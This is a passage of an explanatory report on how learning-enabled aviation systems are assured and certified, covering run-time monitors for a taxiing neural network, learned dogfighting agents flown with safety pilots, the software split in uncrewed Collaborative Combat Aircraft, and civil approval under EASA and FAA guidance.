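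Safety-aware learning is meant to prevent bad behaviour during training, for instance by limiting the actions an agent may try. Neema's example was an autonomous ship that learns to follow an evading vessel. An agent rewarded only for staying close could learn to cut across other ships. The plan therefore required an assurance case that the ship would still obey the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea.

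This kind of training can still go wrong, so the programme also developed assurance monitors. Some enforce a hard limit, such as a minimum distance, and others detect inputs unlike the training data.

Vanderbilt based most of its monitors for unfamiliar inputs on inductive conformal prediction. In this method, developers set aside some ordinary examples and score how unusual each one is compared with the training data. In operation, the monitor scores each new input the same way and compares its score with those of the examples. If only 5 of 1,000 examples are at least as unusual, the new input gets a value of (5 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.006. A low value means there is little reason to trust the network on that input.

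An alarm threshold of 0.01 produces false alarms on about 1% of ordinary images, or one every ten seconds at ten images a second. A lower threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more unusual images. The network can also be wrong on an image that looks entirely familiar.

### What changes in a dynamic assurance case

A dynamic assurance case combines the argument, the conditional evidence and the monitors' output. The idea is older than the programme. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes an underwater vehicle whose assurance argument is incomplete at design time. When the vehicle's software selects a new configuration, it checks that configuration against the requirements and uses the result to complete the argument.

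Asaadi, Denney and Pai worked on the programme for the contractor SGT, later KBR, at a NASA research park. In their view, the written argument is for people to read, so it makes more sense to revise it between missions. During a mission, the aircraft needs something it can compute and act on within a second or two. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) proposes an assurance measure for this, the probability, calculated at run time, that a stated property of the system holds. They demonstrated it on an aircraft that taxis by itself.

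### The taxiing network

A neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters takes each image from a camera on the aircraft's wing as 216,000 numbers (360 × 200 pixels in three colours). It estimates the nose wheel's distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. A conventional controller turns these two estimates into steering commands.

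The network is a frozen model, so the example is easier than some of the systems in DARPA's definition, which includes adaptive components.

The assurance property is a bound on the true offset from the centreline:

|true offset| < 2 m

Staying within 2 metres of the centreline makes the aircraft less likely to leave the paved surface, but the aircraft could still hit an obstacle, so avoiding obstacles is a separate property. Even a perfect estimate from the network would not guarantee the 2-metre bound, because the controller also has to steer the aircraft back in time.

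### Searching for failures in simulation

Boeing gave a team at the University of California, Berkeley, an early version of this system, TaxiNet, without telling them which images it had been trained on. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team tested it with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches simulated conditions for violations of a formally stated requirement. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In most tests the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it, so the team gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

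VerifAI also measures how close a run comes to breaking the requirement. If the aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, the score is 1.5 minus its greatest distance from that line. A run that drifts 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one that drifts 4 metres scores −2.5. Engineers can plot this score against the time of day or the position on the runway to see which conditions produce low scores.

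Across more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. It did badly in early morning light and at an intersection with another runway, where the markings disappeared. It was also erratic on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour stopped. They also replaced the network's estimates with the true values in runs that had failed, and the aircraft then always met the requirement, which showed that the fault was in the network and not in the controller.

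They then trained new versions on the same number of images as the original.

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images from the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version rarely left the runway at the intersection but still strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team further trained the network that had scored 82%, with added intersection images, and its score fell to 73%. Retraining to fix one failure can cause others, so developers have to repeat the earlier tests after every change.

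These percentages depend on the mix of conditions and on the deliberately difficult starts, so they are not failure rates for ordinary taxiing. But they show that the original network couldn't keep to the line across the whole range the team tested. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", and note that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

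### Computing confidence in the network's estimate

An aircraft's true offset is unknown in operation, so the network's error can't be measured directly. Asaadi, Denney and Pai therefore began by predicting the error on each new image, in work first presented in 2019 and described in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023). They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from similar past cases and calculates how uncertain the prediction is.

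Suppose the only past case is an image on which the network was wrong by 0.5 metres, and a new image has similarity *k* to it, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The predicted error on the new image is 0.5*k* metres, and the share of the original variance that remains is 1 − *k*². At *k* = 0.9, the predicted error is 0.45 metres and 19% of the variance remains. At *k* = 0.1, the predicted error is only 0.05 metres, but 99% of the variance remains, so the small predicted error is no reason to trust the network on that unfamiliar image.

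The team tested this on a network trained on images from clear weather at noon. They fitted the Gaussian process to 600 samples from clear and overcast noon conditions and tested it on other images from the same conditions. If the predicted uncertainty is right, about 68% of the errors should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction and 95% within two. The results were 68% and 91%. Uncertainty rose noticeably in fog and in evening light, so it could serve as a warning of unfamiliar conditions. But it was also high for the first 350 or so images of one clear noon run, and some errors there were outside the two-standard-deviation band. The team suspects that the 600 samples didn't cover the noon conditions well enough.

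### From the network to the whole aircraft

For the whole system, Asaadi and colleagues used a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities through conditional probabilities and repeats those links at each time step. They divided the true offset into nine bands, seven of them within 2 metres of the centreline. The assurance measure is the probability that the offset lies in one of those seven bands. If the two outer bands have probabilities of 1% and 5%, for example, the measure is 94%.

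The model obtains the probabilities as follows:

- It starts from the probable position a moment earlier and the network's estimates at that time, to which the controller was responding. Probabilities fitted to simulation data give the chance of moving from each band to each other band.
- A separate set of 280 decision trees, which the team trained on simulated images, estimates the probability of each band directly from the current image.
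- An outlier detector indicates whether the image is too unusual to be a reliable guide to position.

The model can also look ahead by repeating the first step without new images. To see how, reduce the nine bands to "inside" and "outside". Suppose the aircraft is inside with probability 0.9, has a 5% chance of drifting out in the next step, and has a 40% chance of coming back if it is already outside. The probability of being inside after one step is:

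0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895

The actual model predicted about two seconds ahead, in six steps of 0.33 seconds. The team based this on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line. It treated the property as violated if the probability of being outside reached 30%. The team's industrial partners set that threshold using engineering judgement, aiming to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it too often. Software on the aircraft then converted the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

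#### Results of the taxiing experiments

The team built the model from about 37,000 simulated images and tested it in conditions absent from the data used to build it and to train the taxiing network. The table compares the model with accepting the network's own estimate as correct. "Inside recognised" is the share of cases truly within 2 metres that each method classified correctly, and "outside recognised" is the same share for cases beyond 2 metres.

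| Network trained on | Test conditions | Inside recognised: network / model | Outside recognised: network / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 1.00 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.01 / 0.99 |
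| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 0.80 |

In the overcast test at 12:15, the network, which had trained only in clear weather, detected 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the line. The model detected 99% of these cases, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within bounds. Even in clear weather, at 11:45, it missed one in five of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the line.

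Asaadi and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about these results and say that their validation was not exhaustive. The model learned from simulated data, partly under the same kinds of conditions as the network, so an error in the simulator could make both wrong. The researchers argue that their model is simple enough to inspect and formally verify, but they left the assurance of its software to later work.

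The 30% rule also has the weakness that its result depends on how many bands the designers choose. The paper presents it as an advantage that the model spreads probability evenly across the bands when its inputs are unlike its training data. With nine bands, an even spread puts two-ninths of the probability, or 22%, outside the 2-metre limit, so the 30% rule alone would let the aircraft continue even though the model's output gives no information about its position. If the designers had used three inner bands instead of seven, an even spread would put two-fifths, or 40%, outside the limit and the rule would stop the aircraft. The outlier detector or another safeguard might still intervene in the nine-band case.

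#### On a real aircraft

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests with Boeing in a simulator and on a small aircraft. During the live exercise, the programme's methods detected an obstacle and routed the aircraft around it. When someone obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the methods stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The announcement shows that the parts could work together on an aircraft, but not how reliably, because it doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of missed or false alarms. Collins Aerospace also took part, and its monitored taxiing and collision-avoidance tests fall under run-time assurance.

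### Can a number for confidence mislead?

An assurance measure expresses confidence in one property at one moment. Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole assurance argument. Usually an expert rates each item of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 such techniques for NASA, including an earlier one by Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They found that nine of the 12 gave implausible results in some cases.

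One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples starts with an argument that covers 21 hazards with good evidence for each. The technique scores the support for the safety claim at 0.801. They then made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, and the score fell only to 0.765, which is still acceptable under that technique. Next they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence about it had not changed, but the score fell to 0.079. An engineer could therefore hide a serious gap, or create an apparent one, by choosing how finely to divide the hazards. The bands in the taxiing model raise a similar problem.

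In another technique, they cut the confidence that engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. They also found no trustworthy source for most of the input ratings, and few techniques came with a rule for using the result. Without one, nobody can say whether 80% confidence is enough to put a system into service.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that those who propose a technique bear the burden of proof, and that nobody should base a decision to field a critical system on one until strong evidence shows that it works. They suggest testing whether different assessors get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems given low confidence have more accidents.

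#### Measuring the system instead of the argument

The taxiing work avoids part of this objection. Asaadi and colleagues agree that confidence scores for arguments are hard to validate because they rest on subjective ratings. Their own measure concerns the true offset, a physical quantity that a simulator can provide exactly. Other engineers can repeat the comparison and count the errors, and there is a stated threshold for action.

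But this reply covers only measurable properties. People still have to judge whether the team found all the hazards and whether the simulator is realistic enough, because a 95% probability of being within 2 metres doesn't measure either.

#### Putting logic before numbers

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) responds to weak arguments by asking for more rigorous reasoning and an active search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, then challenge it with defeaters, and only then estimate confidence. A numerical score can't make up for missing evidence, because the argument would already have failed the first check.

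Their method also includes assessing how strongly each item of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose a safe network would pass a certain test 99% of the time and an unsafe one 90% of the time. A safe network is then only 1.1 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass is weak evidence of safety. If an unsafe network would pass only 1% of the time, a pass would be strong evidence.

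Bloomfield and Rushby have also abandoned their own earlier formulas for general use. One multiplied together the confidence in each supporting claim, so 20 claims at 95% each gave 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The other added up the doubts, so 20 doubts of 5% left no confidence. Both made the top claim of almost any large argument look weak, whatever its structure.

The new method accounts for why an argument has several supporting claims. Some claims cover different circumstances, while others check the same thing in different ways. Suppose testing would miss 10% of faults and a separate analysis would miss 20%. If the misses are independent, only 2% of faults escape both. If the analysis also misses every fault that testing misses, 10% escape both. In either case, the second check doesn't reduce confidence, although multiplying the confidence in each claim would imply that it does.

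Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers can do harm. They cite the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on risk estimates that left out much of the uncertainty while engineers had serious concerns about the seals. But words can also mislead, as when officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They therefore use numbers to compare costs and confidence and to find the weak parts of an argument.

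In the version they released in March 2026, Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect their method. Even if this is true, it doesn't provide the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for, such as proof that independent assessors reach similar results. The method's inputs are still subjective probabilities. The more convincing part of the reply is the order of the checks, which doesn't depend on accurate numbers.

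Others are more cautious. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, say that problems with interpretation, subjectivity and trustworthiness have limited the use of numerical methods. They propose a language in which assessors describe confidence in deliberately vague terms and can inspect how the terms combine. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the risk that people misuse advanced AI for cyberattacks. According to the paper, the method should give useful comparisons even if it cannot give an absolute probability for the top claim. The paper also cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

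### What the programme led to

The programme's most direct products were tools. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* describes a toolbox that the programme released to researchers, with a further release planned through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It also describes a competition for neural-network verification. Fremont and colleagues published their extensions to VerifAI. Bloomfield and Rushby did their 2025 work for a later DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning.

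Putting the tools into ordinary engineering practice proved harder. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) credit the programme with advances in formal methods and run-time monitoring. But they add that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until the field works out where such methods fit in the wider process of developing, buying and maintaining a system. One of the three worked at the Army Research Laboratory, so this assessment came partly from inside the military.

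Continual assurance was still a research subject in 2025. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that developers often separate design-time and run-time evidence, which makes arguments hard to maintain as systems change. It proposes a framework with design-time, run-time and evolution phases, but implements only the design-time phase. Work on dynamic cases has also reached general AI safety, where *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a 2020 article on the subject by Asaadi, Denney, Pai and others.

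### The approval that the programme did not need

DARPA asked for tools and demonstrations, and the teams didn't have to persuade an airworthiness authority to approve the taxiing system for routine service. After the first phase, Neema said important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. The displays of the assurance measure were also meant for a safety observer crew, which an operational drone may not have.

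An authority would first want to know how severe a runway departure could be and how often the system would allow one. The published results don't show how often. A 95% assurance measure describes the model's confidence at one moment, and it doesn't mean that 5% of taxi runs will fail or that the system meets a limit per flight hour. The model missed 20% of violations on clear late mornings, but that isn't a rate of unsafe taxi runs, because violations were counted by image and one long drift off the centreline can produce many similar images.

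Suppose further tests showed that the network takes the aircraft beyond the 2-metre limit in one taxi run in 100, and that the model fails to warn in one in five of those runs. Unwarned violations would occur in one run in 500. To estimate the risk, the applicant would need to know how often the aircraft leaves the runway in those runs and what damage results. It would also need evidence that these rates apply at real airports, and an agreed way to assure the model's own software.

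## How were learned agents cleared to fly military jets?

Learned agents controlled a fighter in flight in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that began in 2019 and used dogfighting, close-range combat between fighters, as its test problem. In August 2020, agents from eight teams competed in a simulator, and the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. In December 2022, agents flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. In September 2023, they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

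The argument for these flights was that each one, with all its protections in place, was no more dangerous than ordinary flying. This did not require proof that the agents themselves were safe. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test had been "low risk", which in flight testing means no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. Official accounts and interviews describe enough of the protections to reconstruct the argument.

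### A jet made for untested controls

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The school has used it for more than two decades to evaluate unfamiliar control systems. According to ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy* (2023), a recent upgrade included the Model Following Algorithm, which makes the jet respond like a chosen aircraft, and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation, which lets a computer fly it. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that took part in ACE, added software that connected each team's agent to the jet and applied training rules and safety protocols.

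The upgrade left the jet's "safety trips" unchanged. This system, which engineers first proved in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Gray said this can be disconcerting because, for a moment, things still appear to be going wrong.

The trips work the same way whether a neural network or a conventional program has brought the jet close to a limit, so the school could fly agents that Gray called "completely unproven robots". Engineers could swap agents in minutes. In the US Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, an official from a related Air Force programme credits the trips with letting his team update an agent and fly it again within hours.

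*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives official figures of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Because the safety trips stayed the same, evidence about them carried over from one flight to the next. Evidence about the agents carried over less well because the flights did not all test the same model. The total doesn't separate changes to the agents from changes to the software around them.

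### Training in simulation, and what it missed

The agents learned mainly in simulators. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one that switched between several policies, each specialised for a different part of a fight. Shield AI, a software company whose agents flew the X-62A, had its agents fight millions of simulated dogfights a day against a changing league of opponents. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company then tested the agents with real aircraft hardware on the ground before any flight. It expected them to win more than 90% of fights when attacking and to be shot down in fewer than 10% when defending, thresholds that measure fighting skill rather than safety.

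DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added such rules before the live flights. Without them, the safety trips might still have caught an overload, but they would have been the main defence rather than a backup. Frequent trips would also have cut many tests short.

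Even after this work, the agents behaved differently in the air than in simulation. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions "some differences compared to simulation-based results" in the first flights, though no major problems, and gives no details. In an example from Shield AI, pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and they suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the agent's training, and the company reports that later flights were safer and more precise.

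Simulation had not exposed this weakness, or nobody had recognised it there. The pilots noticed it in flight and could describe what was wrong, which is information that a count of simulated victories does not provide. This supports the decision to fly early with people on board, and it means that good simulation results alone would have been weak evidence that the agent was ready.

### From simulated opponents to nose-to-nose passes

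The X-62A made 12 test flights in December 2022, which ACE shared with the related Air Force programme. The agents fought simulated opponents, so there was no second aircraft to hit. The school is at Edwards Air Force Base, which has restricted airspace around it, and the agents stayed within real airspace boundaries as they manoeuvred. Restricted airspace protects other air traffic but not the pilot of an opposing aircraft.

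In tests against a real F-16, the X-62A began on the defensive, then attacked more, and the tests built up to nose-to-nose engagements. This order makes sense as a safety measure because, while the agent is defending, the F-16's human pilot, flying behind, can watch the X-62A and control the distance between the jets. When the two jets meet head-on, the agent's decisions affect that distance as much as the pilot's do.

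Kohler reports that the jets came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If this was the speed at which they were closing, they would have covered those 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Shield AI lists the limits at which the teams would stop a fight as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. The time available at each limit is very different:

- A jet 10,000 feet above the ground, diving vertically at 600 miles per hour, would hit the ground in about 11 seconds.
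- Two jets 1,000 feet apart, closing head-on at 1,200 miles per hour, would collide in just over half a second.

A safety pilot therefore has some time to prevent a crash into the ground but almost none to prevent a head-on collision. Protection against a collision has to come earlier, from how the team sets up each engagement, limits in the agent's software, and the pilot of the other jet.

Air & Space Forces Magazine instead places the 21 flights before the dogfights and gives the speed as Mach 2. Mach 2 is more than 1,300 miles per hour at high altitude and close to an F-16's top speed, so a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour for the two jets is more plausible. The disagreement over the flights matters more because, if the magazine is right, the 21 flights don't show how many times an agent flew against a real opponent.

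Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent independently of the automatic trips. Kohler reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights, so the dogfights did not test whether a safety pilot would take over in time. The automatic trips may have disconnected the agent, but the official accounts give no count of those disconnections.

### Claims made for the flights

James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said the team had shown that "this can be executed safely and responsibly". The flights support that claim for supervised testing, since agents manoeuvred hard near another aircraft, engineers changed the software quickly, and nobody reported an accident. Kohler goes further, presenting the work as a foundation for safer and more reliable AI in commercial aviation too. But 21 flights are far too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs, and officials withheld the dogfight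 results for national security reasons.

In Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, Valpiani said there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

The agents also had a narrow task. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, and that its developers worked with a fixed set of observations and actions. In April 2026, however, the school flew agents that used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights.

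The school also tested extra safety rules that keep agents within limits set by the user. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how another team flew a safety filter on the same jet with a human pilot instead of an agent.

The X-62A's safety argument relies on a person in the cockpit, who takes control of the jet as the last step of a safety trip. An uncrewed aircraft would need something else that could take over. None of this work removes that obstacle to using the argument in service.

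### An agent on an ordinary fighter

Saab, the Swedish aircraft manufacturer, and Helsing, a European defence technology company, kept the safety pilot but did not use an experimental jet. In flights on 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, an agent that Helsing trained by reinforcement learning, controlled a Gripen E fighter. According to Helsing (2025), the pilot switched Centaur on, and it then manoeuvred the aircraft in mock long-range combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The pilot could take back control at any time. A human pilot flew a second Gripen as the opponent.

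The Gripen E keeps its rapid software updates completely separate from its flight control system. According to European Security & Defence's *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025), this separation meant it could carry Centaur without being confined to military test ranges. The flights were also easier to keep safe because they tested long-range combat, in which opponents can stay much further apart than in a dogfight. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and cut off command-and-control data to test how well Centaur performed without it.

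Accounts differ on how much Centaur controlled. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* says that the first two tests were conducted "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed the agent's commands in the third. But an official from the joint team told Janes that a Gripen E took off with the agent on board on 28 May, so the simulator may have been used only for the opponent.

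The pilot's role affects the safety argument because a pilot who carries out each of the agent's commands can refuse a bad one, while a supervising pilot has to notice the mistake after the aircraft has begun to act on it. Helsing's statement describes a supervising pilot, but Helsing made the agent, so the statement is not an independent account.

### Splitting the software of an uncrewed fighter

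The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets intended to fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. They have no safety pilot on board. The programme instead divides the software into two parts. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and handles basic operations such as takeoff, landing and following a set path. Mission autonomy turns a general instruction from a pilot in another aircraft into a series of actions. If the mission software requests a turn, the flight software calculates how to move the control surfaces and keep the aircraft stable.

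The connection between mission software and flight autonomy software follows the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard that the US government owns. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, every aircraft that complies with A-GRA must have flight autonomy software, and every compliant mission program must be able to connect to it. In principle, the Air Force can then replace one company's mission software with another's without changing the flight controls.

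This worked in tests in February 2026. Sidekick, a mission program from Collins Aerospace, directed General Atomics' YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground gave it commands. On 24 February, Anduril's YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind and then switched to Anduril's own Lattice without landing. Anduril said that Hivemind and Lattice completed the same test points, as reported in Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026).

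The safety argument resembles the one for the X-62A, where engineers could change an agent quickly because the safety trips stayed the same. Here, they can change the mission software because the flight software stays the same. In both cases, the part that does not change needs the most evidence.

### What the split has to assume

This argument holds only if every action by the mission software that could endanger the aircraft passes through the interface, and the flight software receives all the data it needs. For example, when the mission software releases a missile, the aircraft becomes lighter and its balance shifts, so the flight software needs data about the release. The two programs may also affect each other without exchanging a command. If the mission software takes too much time on a processor they share, the flight software may respond late.

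The flight software also has to enforce the limits, because stating them in the interface document does not stop the mission software from exceeding them. It must reject any command that would overload the wings, stall the aircraft or take it outside its permitted area, whichever company's program sent it.

Even a valid command can be dangerous. A gentle left turn is within the aircraft's limits, but it could cause a collision if a crewed fighter is flying off the left wing. A series of acceptable headings could take the aircraft too far away to return with its remaining fuel. The flight software can prevent these accidents only if it has information about the other fighter and the fuel needed to return, and the authority to intervene.

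Public descriptions suggest that the mission software does at least part of this job. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that the Air Force unit learning to operate the aircraft treats mission autonomy like a student pilot, who must first learn basics such as holding position and avoiding traffic. *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) quotes a release in which Shield AI says Hivemind can avoid obstacles and reroute around no-fly zones.

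If safe separation from other aircraft depends on the mission software, a new version can introduce a collision hazard even if the flight controls are unchanged. The programme would then have to recheck collision avoidance after an update, which would be hard to do if the unit wants to report a fault after one flight and receive improved software the next day. An independent collision-avoidance function on the flight side would make frequent updates easier to justify.

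The US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents A-GRA as a way to avoid dependence on one supplier and to move software between aircraft. It doesn't discuss hazards from valid commands. The flights with several mission programs are good evidence that the standard makes software portable, but weaker evidence that the interface is complete, because missing information may matter only in conditions the tests did not include.

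### A crash, and the decision to build

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was injured, but the aircraft was a total loss. The crash happened because the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that the company's president attributed the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

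The fault was therefore in the flight software, the part that has to be dependable for the split to work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's report on the February tests had said this software was "already settled", so companies could update their mission programs without worrying about the aircraft's safety. The crash shows that a stable interface gives little protection when the software behind it is new and contains a mistake. It is not evidence against learned components, since neither account blames machine learning or the mission software.

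General Atomics announced a return to flight on 21 May, after changes to the software and a joint review with the Air Force. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Breaking Defense that the response supported a decision to accept "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The test exposed the fault before squadrons depended on the aircraft, but it doesn't show how many other faults remain.

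The crash did not delay production. On 17 June the Air Force awarded contracts to both manufacturers, four months ahead of schedule, and it expected to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. It also put six companies in a pool for mission software and chose three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, to start work. They will compete in two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to name one primary supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027 (Military Times, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). It therefore ordered the aircraft about a year before it expects to choose their main mission software. In September the Air Force raised its plans to at least 500 aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026).

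It is unclear how far this commits the Air Force to learned software. Press reports call Sidekick and Hivemind "AI pilots", but that label can also cover software with hand-written rules. In its account of the X-62A work, Shield AI says it uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", along with other techniques. Public accounts of the CCA programme don't specify how much of Sidekick, Hivemind or Lattice is learned, or which functions the learned parts control. If a learned part only suggests tactics and conventional software keeps the aircraft apart, the safety problem is much smaller than if a neural network does both. The X-62A and Gripen flights are therefore clearer evidence about learned agents than the drone flights, and both aircraft carried a safety pilot.

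## How is a civil approval for a learned function built, and what has been approved?

The X-62A and Gripen flights were supervised tests, and the pilots could take control if a learned agent misbehaved. To sell a learned function for civil aircraft, a manufacturer must show that the function meets the rules in every aircraft that carries it, for as long as it stays in service. EASA and the FAA both keep the usual hazard assessment and design assurance levels, and ask for extra evidence about the data and the trained model.

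This process has produced very little approved equipment. The FAA has agreed on a means of compliance for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. EASA's first approvals were due by the end of 2025, but by October 2026 there was no public confirmation that it had granted any.

### From the hazard to the installed model

Suppose a company wants to sell a camera system for small aeroplanes that detects other aircraft and warns the pilot. The engineers begin, as they would with any equipment, by asking how it could fail and what could happen as a result. It could miss an aircraft, report one that isn't there, or give the wrong direction. If the pilot still keeps a lookout and the system only adds a warning, the engineers might class a miss as major, which usually means DAL C. If the system also steered the aeroplane, a miss could be catastrophic, which usually means DAL A.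 The same network could therefore need a different DAL in each product, because the DAL depends on what the aircraft and crew do with the network's output.

EASA also sorts applications into four AI levels by how they divide the work between people and machines, according to its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

| AI level | Role of the AI | Example |
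|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting sensor records |
| 1 | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions | Warning a pilot about traffic |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Taxiing while the crew supervise |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Avoiding traffic on an uncrewed aircraft |

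The AI level helps determine which guidance applies, particularly on the human role, but it doesn't measure how severe a failure would be. A Level 1 system that recommends a landing speed could still contribute to a serious accident if the pilot had no practical way to check the figure.

#### Conditions and requirements

The company next defines the operational design domain, which for the traffic warning might be daylight with visibility of at least 5 kilometres. These limits alone don't describe the domain well enough, because two sets of images can both meet them and still differ greatly. For example, if 95% of the images show farmland, a network can score well on average and still do badly over cities.

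Engineers then turn the requirements for the whole system into requirements for its learned part. Suppose the pilot needs 20 seconds of warning, and the two aircraft approach each other at 150 metres per second. The system must detect the other aircraft at a distance of:

150 m/s × 20 s = 3,000 m

At 3,000 metres, a wingspan of 11 metres covers an angle of about 11 / 3,000 radians, or 0.21 degrees. If the camera spreads a 60-degree view over 4,000 pixels, each pixel covers 0.015 degrees, and the aircraft is about 14 pixels wide. The engineers can require the network to detect aircraft of that width at a stated rate, and testers can check whether it does.

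The draft civil standard, ARP6983/ED-324, places such requirements on a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need. SAE International & EUROCAE treat it as "a single entity for assurance purposes". This makes sense because a network with good weights may still miss an aircraft if the software that shrinks each camera image has blurred small objects.

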